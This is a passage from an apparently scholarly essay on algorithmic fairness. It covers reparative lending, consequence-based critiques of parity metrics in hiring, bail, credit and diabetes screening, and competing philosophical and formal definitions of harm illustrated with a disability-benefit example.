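Most applicants would seem to need help with either a down payment or debts, but not both. Dividing the totals by the conventional averages gives about 21,600 people receiving down-payment help and about 17,600 receiving help with debts, which together roughly equals the number who could qualify. So and colleagues nevertheless present the averages as if a typical applicant needed both.

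The team used the method to assess a real programme in Evanston, Illinois. The city offered $25,000 for housing to Black residents who had lived there, or whose ancestors had, between 1919 and the late 1960s. In the surrounding county, using that sum as a down payment would have secured a prime conventional loan for only 27% of the rejected Black applicants. Using it to pay debts over two years would have helped 67% of those seeking FHA loans, though some would still have had debts when the money ran out.

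These figures are rough, because the records contain no credit scores. They also measure the cost of getting a loan, which may be very different from the harm that discrimination did to a family. People too poor to apply receive nothing, although they may have lost the most.

### Who pays, and who qualifies

A bank can object that it did not draw the maps. Under Hellman's principle, it should take responsibility for what its own decision adds to the injustice, not for the maps themselves. But the fact that it did not draw them is still a reason to share the cost widely, as a law covering every insurer would. The mortgage proposal goes further by charging the cost to governments, some of which took part in the discrimination.

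Identifying the right recipients is harder. Hellman thinks a lender should act on the best available evidence, and give the duty less weight the less likely it is that injustice caused the applicant's disadvantage. This approach may be enough to decide between two similar applicants, but a large payment requires better proof. Evanston's residence rule ties the money to a place and period of discrimination, but it excludes people whose families suffered the same treatment elsewhere. Imprecision matters less on Eidelson's view, because a programme that aims to change a pattern can succeed without establishing what happened to each recipient.

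Accurate evidence also protects other people. The insurer's customers lose $8 each, but the harm from a mistaken release from jail can fall on one person. If a court raised its threshold for Black defendants and released 100 more people, each with a 30% risk of rearrest, it should expect about 30 rearrests. Supporters could reply that detention often does more harm than it prevents, as Stevenson and Mayson calculated, but that is a reason to release defendants of every race. The mortgage proposal largely avoids the problem because it leaves the lender's criteria unchanged and improves the applicant's finances. A larger down payment also reduces the lender's loss if the borrower defaults.

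Changing scores according to race may be unlawful, and Davis and colleagues expect resistance from courts and from people who believe that society already rewards merit. A programme can sometimes avoid these obstacles by naming the injury instead of the group, as the insurance laws do when they protect victims of abuse without mentioning sex. In housing, however, naming only the injury may sacrifice much of the benefit. *Race-neutral vs race-conscious* (So and D'Ignazio, 2023) modelled a hypothetical national lending programme for Black borrowers and estimated that it would be two to three times as effective at closing the racial gap in housing wealth as existing forms of special lending programme.

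Davis sees algorithms as a strategic place to start on reparations while sweeping claims may seem too big to win support. But voters who would reject open reparations have reason to feel deceived if they discover them built into a hiring score. Evanston's payments are easier to defend because the city announced who would be paid and how much.

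## Judging an algorithm by its effects on inequality and power

Some critics argue from the past injustices that put people at a disadvantage, while others, many of them economists, judge a decision rule by how it will affect the distribution of income, health or liberty.

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, imagines a company that uses an algorithm to choose whom to promote. Lakisha and Jamal, who are Black, lose out to white colleagues because the algorithm predicts that Lakisha is more likely to have children and Jamal to have older relatives to care for. These responsibilities might make them less available outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system does not discriminate, since it maximises profit as the company intended. Kasy thinks most fairness metrics rest on the economist's reasoning.

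### Merit and outcomes

*Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020) distinguishes between merit and outcomes. Merit, M, is whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity or a defendant's risk of rearrest. The outcome, Y, is what the person affected by the decision cares about, such as income or days in jail. The fairness criteria of separation and sufficiency compare decisions with M, which the label is supposed to record, and leave Y out.

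Kasy and Abebe make three complaints about such metrics:

- They accept any inequality that differences in merit can justify, wherever those differences came from.
- They consider only how one system treats people, and not whether that treatment adds to inequality elsewhere or offsets it.
- They compare groups, so they overlook inequality within a group.

They support the first complaint with the example of an employer who predicts productivity perfectly and hires everyone whose productivity exceeds the wage. If workers are either productive or not, this employer satisfies predictive parity by definition. The result is similar to Wachter and colleagues' perfect-classifier test, but adds the employer's profit motive. An employer can violate the metric only by failing to maximise profit, mismeasuring productivity or predicting it imperfectly.

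Kasy later proved an approximate version. Let a productive worker be worth 1 and an unproductive one 0, let w be the wage, and let R be the profit the employer loses, per applicant, by not knowing everyone's productivity. The difference between the two groups' true positive rates is then at most:

R / min(w, 1 − w) × [1/P(A = 1, M = 1) + 1/P(A = 0, M = 1)]

Suppose the groups are the same size, half of each is productive and the wage is 0.5. If the employer misjudges 1% of applicants, the true positive rates can differ by at most 8 percentage points. If it misjudges 10%, the limit is 80 points, which allows almost any difference. Kasy is right that the conflicts between metrics disappear as profit approaches this ideal maximum, but many real predictions are far from it. COMPAS misclassified about a third of defendants in each racial group, so the metrics can still detect something there besides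 a failure to pursue the court's own goal.

### Less unfairness, more inequality

Kasy and Abebe illustrate the second complaint with a hiring subsidy. Half of the applicants belong to a disadvantaged group, and half of each group is productive. The government pays the employer 1 for each person it hires from the disadvantaged group, so the employer hires everyone in that group but only the productive members of the other. Advantaged people start with an outcome of 1 and disadvantaged people with 0, and a job adds 1.

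| Each row is a quarter of applicants | Outcome with the subsidy | Outcome without it |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, productive | 2 | 2 |
| Advantaged, unproductive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, productive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, unproductive | 1 | 0 |

With the subsidy, all the advantaged recruits are productive but only half the disadvantaged ones are, so predictive parity fails. If the government ends the subsidy, the employer hires only productive people and predictive parity holds. But the variance of outcomes, a measure of their spread, rises from 3/16 to 1/2, and the difference between the groups' average outcomes from 0.5 to 1.

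The example proves that a fairness metric can improve while inequality gets worse. The calculation leaves out whoever pays for the subsidy, so it doesn't prove that the subsidy is good policy.

Enforcing parity can also increase inequality within a group. In another of their examples, an employer is willing to hire everyone in group 0, although they are less productive on average than the recruits from group 1. When the government requires predictive parity, the employer complies by rejecting the less productive half of group 0. That half was already worse off, so the difference in outcomes within group 0 doubles.

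### Jail time under three sets of scores

Kasy and Abebe also used the Broward County data from the COMPAS dispute to simulate jail time under three sets of scores. The first lowers every Black defendant's score by one point and raises every white defendant's by one point. The second keeps the actual scores. The third imitates perfect prediction by giving the maximum score of 10 to everyone recorded as reoffending within two years and 1 to everyone else.

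| | Adjusted scores | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants scoring above 4 who reoffended | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| White defendants scoring above 4 who reoffended | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Mean days in jail, Black defendants | 49.1 | 53.0 | 65.9 |
| Mean days in jail, white defendants | 36.9 | 29.5 | 42.9 |
| Racial gap in days | 12.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
| Interquartile range in days | 23.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |

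The interquartile range is the width of the band that contains the middle half of defendants. Predictive parity improves with each column, and Kasy and Abebe write that inequality also increases at each step, both between and within racial groups. Their figures only partly support this. The racial gap nearly doubles between the adjusted and the actual scores. Under perfect prediction, the overall spread more than doubles, but the racial gap does not grow.

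Another drawback of the adjusted scores is that they narrow the gap mostly by keeping white defendants in jail longer, by 7.4 days on average. Only about a third of the improvement comes from releasing Black defendants 3.9 days sooner. Lowering Black defendants' scores and leaving white defendants' alone would have cut the gap to about 20 days without lengthening anyone's stay.

For the simulation, Kasy and Abebe must estimate how much a higher score lengthens time in jail. They assume that scores are as good as random among defendants of the same race, sex and age with similar criminal records and charges. They call this assumption strong, and it may well be false. For example, a defendant without steady work might receive a higher score and also be unable to afford bail, in which case the estimated effect of the score would include the effect of poverty. Kasy and Abebe also count only jail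 time as an outcome, so the table omits the crimes that a court could prevent with perfect predictions.

### Welfare weights as a measure of power

Kasy and Abebe also want to know who chose the goal that the algorithm pursues. They propose a way to measure power that reverses a standard method in economics. Economists often assign each person a welfare weight, which is the value that society places on a small gain for that person, and then look for the policy with the highest weighted total. Kasy and Abebe start from the rule already in use and calculate which weights would make it the best choice. If selecting someone costs c and is expected to improve their outcome by b, the implied weight ω is:

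- ω > c / b for people whom the rule selects
- ω < c / b for people whom it rejects

Suppose a training scheme costs $1,000 a place. It would raise a university graduate's earnings by $500 and an early school leaver's by $2,000, but the agency running it admits only graduates. That choice implies a weight above 2 on each dollar a graduate gains and below 0.5 on each dollar a school leaver gains. The agency is acting as if a dollar for a graduate mattered more than four times as much as a dollar for a school leaver.

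This calculation can reveal a priority that nobody has stated, but it is a doubtful measure of power. The agency may be wrong about who benefits, in which case the weights reflect its mistake. A warehouse that hires only strong young people implicitly gives them high weights, but this does not mean they have any power over it. Kasy and Abebe's argument about ownership is more useful. They point out that whoever controls the data and the software usually decides what counts as merit, and that history and politics determined who gained that control.

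### What happens when borrowers come back

A loan also changes the borrower's position the next time they apply. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) presents an early and influential model of this effect, in which a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default.

In a later simulation, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo's *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and raises the borrower's score by 75 points. A default costs the bank 5 units and lowers the score by 150 points.

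| Chance of repaying | Bank's expected gain | Expected change in borrower's score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.4 | +52.5 |
| 75% | −0.5 | +18.75 |
| 50% | −2.0 | −37.5 |

The bank breaks even on a loan when the borrower has an 83% chance of repaying, but the borrower's credit score can be expected to rise at any chance above 67%. A bank that maximises profit therefore turns away people whose chance of repaying is between those figures, although a loan would probably help them. Requiring equal selection rates benefits the disadvantaged group if it leads the bank to lend to these people, but each extra loan to someone below 67% lowers the group's average score.

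Liu and colleagues proved that requiring equal selection rates or equal true positive rates can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. In their model, profit maximisation never lowers the average as long as the bank has a higher break-even point than the borrower. The risk of lowering the average is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then earns most of its profit from the majority. It keeps lending to the majority as before and raises the minority's rate to match, even if many of the new borrowers default. Equal true positive rates can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone.

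These results assume that the scores are accurate. If the bank underestimates how reliably the disadvantaged group repays, it lends that group too little, and both fairness rules help in more cases. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the bank could drop the comparison between groups and choose the lending policy that most raises the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit.

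Valdrighi and colleagues asked whether a fairer lending rule could eventually be better for the bank too. Lending to people just below the break-even point costs the bank very little, and those who repay come back as safer customers. Using American credit data, they simulated a policy that puts some weight on the worse-off group and never lowers any group's approval rate. The bank's initial profit-maximising threshold for Black applicants was a score of about 655. The bank did best on returning applicants if it had earlier used a threshold of about 580. This comparison leaves out what the bank lost on the first round of loans.

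Equalising approval rates worked less well. It also led the bank to raise the threshold for white applicants, from about 600 to 700 in some runs, which cost the bank more than it gained from lending to more Black applicants.

A third simulation shows that accuracy can be a misleading measure of success. Valdrighi and colleagues considered an extreme case in which scores can fall after a default but never rise. As the bank approved more Black applicants, some defaulted and became less creditworthy. The bank's accuracy later improved because more of the people it then refused were bad risks, so judging it by accuracy alone would have missed the harm the loans did to borrowers.

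### Changing the penalty instead of the threshold

These models change who gets a loan but keep its consequences fixed. Working with Anette Hosoi, Zhang (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, modelled what happens when policymakers change the consequences too. A borrower's chance of repaying, π, rises by k after a payment on time and falls by c × k after a late one. For someone with a loan, the expected change is:

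k × [(1 + c)π − c]

Let k be 5 percentage points and c be 2, so that a late payment hurts twice as much as an on-time payment helps. A borrower with a 90% chance of repaying then gains 3.5 points on average, while one with a 70% chance gains 0.5. The gap between them grows from 20 points to 23, even though the bank treated them identically.

In this model, the same threshold is best for both groups, and with these numbers it is a two-thirds chance of repayment. If the advantaged group is ahead across the whole range and nobody is yet certain to repay, the gap at that threshold will persist or grow. Moving the threshold can narrow the gap only if the advantaged group loses more than the disadvantaged one. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many consider it a strong objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

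Policymakers can also reduce c. If the borrower with the 70% chance faced no penalty for a late payment, they would also gain 3.5 points and the gap would stop growing. Zhang suggests reducing the damage that one late payment does to a credit score and making it easier to pause mortgage payments in a crisis. Reducing penalties may matter even more for renters, because one missed payment can lead to an eviction filing and then to problems with health and work. Reducing c is a mathematical version of Green's structural response, which is to reduce how much depends on a decision.

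Zhang then compared three policies: changing only the threshold, reducing the penalty for everyone, and reducing it only for the disadvantaged group. A policymaker who cared mostly about closing the gap often did best by changing only the threshold, because the model counts any narrowing of the gap in full, even when it comes from making the better-off group worse off. One who cared mostly about total gains was more likely to favour reducing the penalty only for the disadvantaged group. Part of this result comes from assuming that the same resources reduce the penalty twice as far when they go to one group instead of two. That seems reasonable for groups of equal size, but targeting one group might cost more in a real programme.

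A bank can apply the same threshold to everyone and still widen the gap if the consequences of the loan favour people who are already secure. This general point does not depend on the application to Massachusetts mortgage data, which is only illustrative because it predicts risk from four features and counts a single late payment as failure.

### When parity makes patients worse off

Some of the strongest critics of parity rules also judge algorithms by their consequences. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) test three common rules on diabetes screening, using risks estimated from a survey of 18,000 American adults. Screening takes patients' time and money, and they cite research suggesting that it is worthwhile for people with a risk above 1.5%.

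One rule forbids the model to use race. It then underestimates the risk of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimates that of white patients. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, it estimates a risk of 1.15%, which is too low for a test, though the true risk is close to 2%. Overall, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have one they did not need.

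The other two rules are equal screening rates and equal rates of missed cases. Both require different thresholds for different groups.

| | Asian patients screened if risk exceeds | White patients screened if risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Best decision for each patient | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Equal screening rates | about 2.5% | about 1% |
| Equal rates of missed cases | about 2.5% | about 0.9% |

Under either form of parity, Asian patients with a 2% risk go without a useful test and white patients with a 1.2% risk have one that probably isn't worth the trouble, so parity leaves some patients in both groups worse off and benefits no one.

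This is a decisive argument against imposing parity everywhere, and Kasy and Abebe could accept it. They make a similar point with their own example of an employer who meets a parity rule by rejecting people. Both teams judge metrics by their results, and both are willing to use race when it improves those results. They also agree about labels. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that a model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimates diabetes most for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients, so they added blood test results to the label.

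They differ mainly over what to take as given. In diabetes screening, the clinic and the patient want the same thing, so merit and outcome almost coincide. In hiring or bail, merit and outcome diverge because nearly everyone wants the job or their freedom. Accurate prediction then serves the decision-maker, but it benefits the person only if the prediction is favourable. Kasy and Abebe also ask why some people have less merit to begin with. Screening decisions don't require an answer to that question, because a clinic has to test the patients it has, whatever made them ill.

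### Who chooses the outcome and the weights

Anyone who judges an algorithm by its consequences instead of by fairness metrics has to decide which consequences count. In Kasy and Abebe's guide to auditing an algorithm, the auditor must choose the outcome, the measure of inequality or welfare, and the population before calculating anything.

Each choice can change how an algorithm is judged. Releasing more defendants looks better if the audit measures only jail time than if it also counts the victims of crime. A new hiring rule may greatly increase inequality among one employer's applicants but have no visible effect on inequality in the country. Kasy adds that welfare could mean legal rights, resources, opportunities or how people's lives actually turn out, and that someone has to decide whether to include foreigners, future generations and animals.

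The weights matter just as much. One measure Kasy and Abebe use is the average of Y raised to a power γ below 1. If γ is 0.5, an extra dollar for someone with $10,000 counts twice as much as one for someone with $40,000. As γ approaches 1, the two weights become almost equal. Researchers can't determine the right value of γ from data on loans or arrests.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 Americans how an imaginary city should spend $10,000 on rides to court for people who might otherwise miss a hearing and go to jail. The city is half Black and half white, and its Black residents live farther from the court, so their rides cost more. Spending the money where it prevents the most missed hearings would get 730 more people to court, but only about 30% of the rides would go to Black residents. Giving them half the rides would reduce the total to 710. Only 19% of respondents chose the most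 efficient plan. The most popular plan divided the rides equally between the two groups, and some respondents wanted to give Black residents more than half.

The answers varied widely, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues treat such polls as only one input to policy. The people who wrote the poll's options had also already made part of the decision by treating the budget as fixed and not asking whether a missed hearing should lead to jail.

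The people who control an algorithm have a further advantage because auditors need data from them. To learn how a decision affects people, an auditor has to compare similar people who received different decisions. Kasy points out that a rule that never varies its decisions does not provide such comparisons. An auditor can still compare people just above and below a cutoff, but this reveals little about people further from it. The surest remedy is to make some decisions at random, which only the organisation running the algorithm can do. A company that prefers not to know how its rule affects the people it rejects can therefore make it hard for anyone else to find out.

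## Harm: worse off than what?

An auditor who has all the data about a decision still needs something to compare the result with before calling it harmful. The most widely held view is the counterfactual comparative account, which Hanna (2015) defends against its critics in *Harm*. On this account, an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off, on the whole, than they would have been without it. Nobody has to be at fault, so a storm can harm a farmer. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save the patient's life does the patient no harm overall. In *Harm to Others* (1984), a book on the limits of criminal law, Joel Feinberg preferred a narrower sense, in which a setback to someone's interests counts as harm only if it also wrongs them. A shop that loses customers to a better rival suffers a setback but, in Feinberg's sense, no harm.

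### One payment, three baselines

Suppose a woman receives $100 a week in disability benefit. An automated system reassesses her case and raises the payment to $120. The caseworker the system replaced would have awarded $150, and a just scheme would pay $200.

| Baseline | Payment for comparison | Effect of paying $120 |
|---|---|---|
| How she was before | $100 | $20 better off |
| How she would have been otherwise | $150 | $30 worse off |
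| What she was entitled to | $200 | $80 short |

The before-and-after baseline is easy to check, because the office has a record of both payments. But it gives the wrong answer when things were going to change anyway. A patient taking a drug that slows a fatal disease may be sicker than last year, even though the drug has helped him. Few philosophers take this baseline seriously, but Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, argues that it can be defended against such cases. Unruh combines it with the idea that being badly off is a harm in itself.

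The counterfactual baseline gives the right answer in the drug case, but it also accepts any injustice in what would have happened otherwise. Suppose caseworkers habitually awarded $120 to members of this woman's ethnic group and $150 to everyone else with the same disability. A system that learned from their decisions and paid her $120 would leave her as well off as she would have been without it, so by this baseline it would do her no harm.

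She is still $80 short under the entitlement baseline, however the caseworkers behaved. But this baseline requires a theory of what she is due, and we can't tell from the $80 who caused the shortfall.

Alastair Norcross thinks looking for the correct row of the table is a mistake. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* describes him as holding that we can say only that paying $120 is worse for her than one alternative and better than another. Norcross defends this view in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025) against Eggleston, who holds that some acts simply harm people. Ben Bradley went further in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), calling the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" that philosophers should replace with better-behaved notions. Someone who only wants to describe the claimant's position loses little by following Norcross or Bradley, since the table contains all the facts.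 But a court that awards compensation has to choose a figure, and so does a developer who wants a program to avoid doing harm.

### Two formal definitions

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the comparative account into a formula. It compares the action taken, a, with a default action, ā. Let x stand for the facts about the person, y for the actual outcome, and U for how good an outcome is for them. The harm is a sum over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced:

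h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The "max" keeps possible gains from cancelling possible losses. If dollars measure how well off the claimant is, the harm is the default payment minus $120, or zero if that is negative. The harm is $0 if the default is to leave her payment alone, $30 if it is to ask the caseworker, and $80 if it is to apply the just scheme.

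The formula can distinguish between actions with equally good results. For example, a disease might kill half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. In this example, the default is no treatment, and a patient's response to treatment is unrelated to whether they would have recovered without it.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
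|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Saved by the treatment | 30% | 40% |
| Killed, but would have lived untreated | 0% | 10% |

A program that maximised survival would rate the treatments equally. Richens and colleagues propose that it maximise U − λh instead, where U is utility, h is harm and λ is the extra weight given to harm. With any λ above zero, the program would choose treatment 1, which they say doctors also prefer.

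Researchers can't calculate the harm figure from survival statistics alone, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. For either treatment, a trial that recorded only survival rates would show that between 0% and 20% of patients died of the treatment and would otherwise have lived. To narrow that range, researchers need a causal model of how each treatment works.

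Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action. This is a level of well-being, d, below which a person may count as harmed. An action that leads to outcome o harms someone if:

1. the outcome is worse than the default, so u(o) < d; and
2. there is an alternative action and a better outcome o′, such that doing the first action rather than the alternative caused o rather than o′.

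A stricter version adds that the alternative would not actually have led to something even worse. In a companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same team measures the amount of harm as:

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

If the agent had several alternatives, harm is measured against the one that gives the largest figure, so the amount depends on what the agent could have done. Suppose the default is the just payment of $200 and the system paid the claimant $120. If the benefits office could choose only between the system and the caseworker, the best available result was $150, so the office harmed her by $30. The legislature could have enacted the just scheme, so its failure to do so harmed her by $80. The $30 is part of the $80, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

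### How existing practice becomes the default

Neither team offers a general method for choosing the default, and both regard this flexibility as an advantage. For example, Beckers and colleagues think a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Custom is a reasonable guide to tipping, but a poor one where the custom is unjust. People whom officials have always underpaid may expect nothing better, so if the default were based on expectations, the next underpayment would count as harmless.

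Neither definition requires such a default, and a critic can set it at $200. But researchers have records of existing practice and seldom of a just alternative. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) counts a harm when an expert using the system makes a mistake she would have avoided without it. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a critique of the counterfactual definition, compares a new treatment with the existing standard of care. These are sensible ways to check whether a new tool makes things worse. But if doctors already overlook a disease in Black patients, and the tool leads them to overlook it in the same patients, the measured harm is zero.

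Other papers treat the baseline for harm differently. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares any two actions and counts a harm when the action that does better on average leaves a particular person worse off than the other action would have. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) does not fix a baseline, and argues that observers can roughly infer from an AI's behaviour how much harm it expects a decision to cause.

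Another problem with using a default action, Beckers and colleagues point out, is that anyone who performs it does no harm by definition. If clinical guidelines are the default and a doctor follows them, the formula gives a harm of zero even when the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Likewise, a benefits office that made its own rules the default could never harm anyone by following them. Richens and colleagues answer that the question is whether the drug harmed the patient, so the right comparison is with no treatment. Beckers and colleagues reply that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that refuses to treat anyone does no harm.

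Their own default for the two treatments is that the patient is cured. By that standard, treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills, and treatment 1 harms the 16% who die after receiving it but would have lived if given treatment 2. Both teams conclude that treatment 1 is less harmful, but they disagree about whether it harms anyone.

Leaving options off the list of alternatives can also protect existing practice. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car. The manufacturer allows drivers ten seconds to take control, so the car doesn't alert its driver, Bob, and steers into a fence, injuring him. If the only alternative was a worse crash, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have swerved safely. If he is right and the model includes that option, the car strictly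 harmed him. Similarly, a welfare agency that considers only which software to buy leaves out the option of raising the payments.

### Pre-emption and failing to help

Bradley considered pre-emption one of two especially serious problems for the comparative account. Pre-emption occurs when a harmful event prevents another that would have done the same damage. Suppose a fraud-detection program wrongly stops a man's benefits on Monday, and a prejudiced official would otherwise have stopped them that afternoon. The man is no worse off than he would have been, so by the counterfactual baseline, the program did not harm him. This is a bad result for anyone concerned with structural injustice, because the more people would have mistreated him anyway, the harder it is to show that any of them harmed him.

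The before-and-after and entitlement baselines both show that he is worse off, but connecting his loss to the program requires a theory of causation. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the official did not stop the payments, then ask what would have happened without the program. The man would have been paid, so the program harmed him. Richens and colleagues reach the same answer by ignoring the program's effect on the official. They let the user decide which effects to ignore, and Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the user too much freedom to choose the result.

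Richens and colleagues object in turn that holding facts fixed can lead us to find harm where there was none. A soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. A rescue could not have saved him, but it would have succeeded if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier. This is a weakness of the method, though a smaller one for public policy than letting every discriminator escape blame by pointing to the next.

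Bradley's other problem is how to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so the simple comparative account implies that she harmed him. Both formal definitions avoid this result by setting the default at no gift. Richens and colleagues add that the default changes if Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid. Under the before-and-after baseline, Alice does not harm Bob as a friend who keeps her clubs, regardless of what he is owed. But the baseline also implies that she does not harm him as a clerk who keeps the clubs he paid for, since he had no clubs beforehand.

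An entitlement therefore explains the difference between the friend and the clerk. Entitlement also determines whether the claimant's missing $30 is a harm. It is a harm if she had a claim to what the caseworker would have paid, and a lost favour if the caseworker was merely generous. Someone who adopts the counterfactual baseline to avoid arguing about justice will still have to argue about it in these cases.

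### Harm spread over many people

An automated error might take $1 from each of a million people. We can detect losses of this size with any of the three baselines, but someone has to decide how they add up. Norcross argued that most people consider one early death worse than any number of moderate headaches. But if we simply add harms together, enough headaches must outweigh the death.

Simply adding up harms also ignores who bears them. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. They think it matters whether those 1,000 people are randomly selected or are all poor African Americans. Their solution adds a penalty, α, when the average harm to a listed group exceeds the average for the whole population by more than a set amount, β.

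The average harm here is 0.01. If all 1,000 victims belong to a group of 5,000, that group's average is 0.2, so a β of 0.1 triggers the penalty. If the victims are chosen at random, the group's average will be close to 0.01 and there is no penalty. Someone has to list the groups in advance and choose α and β, so this measure of harm requires the same decisions about social categories as a fairness metric. Beckers and colleagues also suggest treating the one person who dies as a group, but a fixed penalty only raises the number of headaches needed to outweigh the death.

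A harm can also have several causes, each sufficient on its own. Suppose a landlord rejects any applicant flagged by at least one of three screening programs, and all three wrongly flag the same woman. Each company can truthfully say that she would have lost the flat without its flag. The definition by Beckers and colleagues allows several events to form a single cause, so the three flags together harmed her even though no single flag did. This correctly counts her loss as a harm, but it doesn't settle what each company owes her. Steinhoff (2012) similarly argues in *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor* that even if rich states harm the world's poor, it does not follow that each of their citizens does.

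### Harm without a harmer

The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung wanted a concept of violence that would apply even if no individual had done anything violent. *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (Galtung, 1969) defines violence as the cause of the difference between what people's lives could be and what they are. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was not violence, because it was probably unavoidable, but a death from tuberculosis today is violence if medicine could have prevented it. Galtung calls violence personal if there is an actor and structural if there is none. A husband who beats his wife commits personal violence, but when a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance, the violence is structural.

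Galtung's baseline is what a society could achieve with its knowledge and resources, which may be more than anyone is entitled to. If the state could afford to pay the claimant $300, she is $180 below her potential, even though justice requires only $200. Pre-emption and thinly spread causes don't create problems for this baseline, because it doesn't depend on what any one person did. But it removes the distinction between harming and failing to help, since any avoidable shortfall counts as violence. It is also hard to apply when resources are scarce. If two patients need the only available liver, doctors could have prevented either death but not both.

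Chisari (2024), in *Revisiting structural violence*, reports that critics find the concept too vague. Galtung admitted that "potential" is hard to define outside physical health, and suggested relying on values that most people share, such as literacy. But widely shared values can reflect the status quo. Where most people think girls need little schooling, their lack of education might not count as a loss under a test based on shared values.

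Galtung's definition identifies a loss but leaves open who should do something about it. Iris Marion Young, who described Sandy's search for a home, addressed that question in *Responsibility and Global Justice* by contrasting two models of responsibility. The liability model assigns responsibility to whoever caused a harm, usually by departing from normal conduct. The social-connection model assigns it to everyone who contributes to the processes that produce an injustice, without singling out perpetrators. It also includes a judgment of the background conditions that the liability model treats as normal. This shared responsibility is mainly forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting together.

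On this model, the programmers, officials, legislators and voters behind the benefits system may all have a duty to help reform it, and nobody needs to calculate how much of the $80 each of them caused. This is useful when many people each contributed a little, but less so when one contributor is plainly to blame, because a company that concealed a known error should pay for the harm as well as help with reform. A court can still hold the company liable while everyone else shares the forward-looking duty. Beck (2020), in *Two forms of responsibility*, agrees with Young that structural injustice calls for a new conception of responsibility, but rejects several of the assumptions behind the contrast between the two models.

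### Does an entitlement baseline make "harm" redundant?

If people are harmed whenever they have less than justice requires, "harm" may seem to add nothing to "injustice". The philosophers Thomas Pogge and Alan Patten debated a version of this problem in relation to world poverty. Many people accept a strict duty not to harm others but only a weak duty to help them. In *Severe Poverty as a Violation of Negative Duties*, Pogge (2005) argues that the strict duty is enough to condemn the present global economy, because rich countries and the elites of poor ones impose rules that foreseeably keep people in severe poverty when other feasible rules would not. On this view, the rules harm the poor to the extent that they leave them worse off than they would be under a just order.

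Patten, in *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, replies that the answer depends on what "just" means. It could mean only that the rules of trade are fair. If 18 million people a year die from poverty, and 2 million would still die under fair rules, then the present rules cause 16 million deaths a year. But Patten made up the 2 million figure to illustrate the argument and considers it far too low, because governments of poor countries can fail their own citizens even when trade is fair. Many people would therefore remain poor under fair rules without counting as harmed.

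Alternatively, a just order could be one in which nobody falls avoidably below a minimum standard of living. A rich country then harms people if it could lift them above that minimum by changing the rules and does not. Patten objects that this relabels a duty to help as a duty not to harm, and anyone who rejected the first duty will reject the second. The definition also ignores who was responsible for acting. If wealthy citizens of the poor country could have ended the poverty themselves, it seems unfair to say that foreigners caused it. The claimant's software vendor could likewise object to being blamed for the whole $80, since the legislature set the rates.

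Pogge answers that the standard is minimal, requiring only that an order that some people impose on others should fulfil human rights as far as reasonably possible. The standard doesn't cover a stranger who merely fails to help, but it does cover a benefits office, whose claimants cannot take their case elsewhere. People who disagree about what institutions owe will also disagree about what is reasonable, however, so Pogge's reply narrows Patten's objection but doesn't defeat it.

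Another reply is that "harm" and "unjust" would still differ in meaning. A system that overpaid the minister's friends would be unjust but would harm no claimant if all the others received the full $200. "Harm" also implies a victim and an amount, while "unjust" does not. So "harm" would not be strictly redundant, although "shortfall" would convey the same meaning with less risk of confusion.

The most practical reason to argue over the definition of "harm" is that laws use the word. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposed European AI Act. If regulators took harm to mean being worse off than before automation, an agency that faithfully automated an unjust scheme would have no harm to report. Patten would advise stating the duty to help openly instead of broadening "harm" to include it. An agency could do this by dividing the claimant's $80 shortfall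 into two parts. She lost $30 because the system replaced the caseworker, and the office and its vendor should answer for that. She would have been short the other $50 even if the caseworker had stayed, and only the legislature can provide it.

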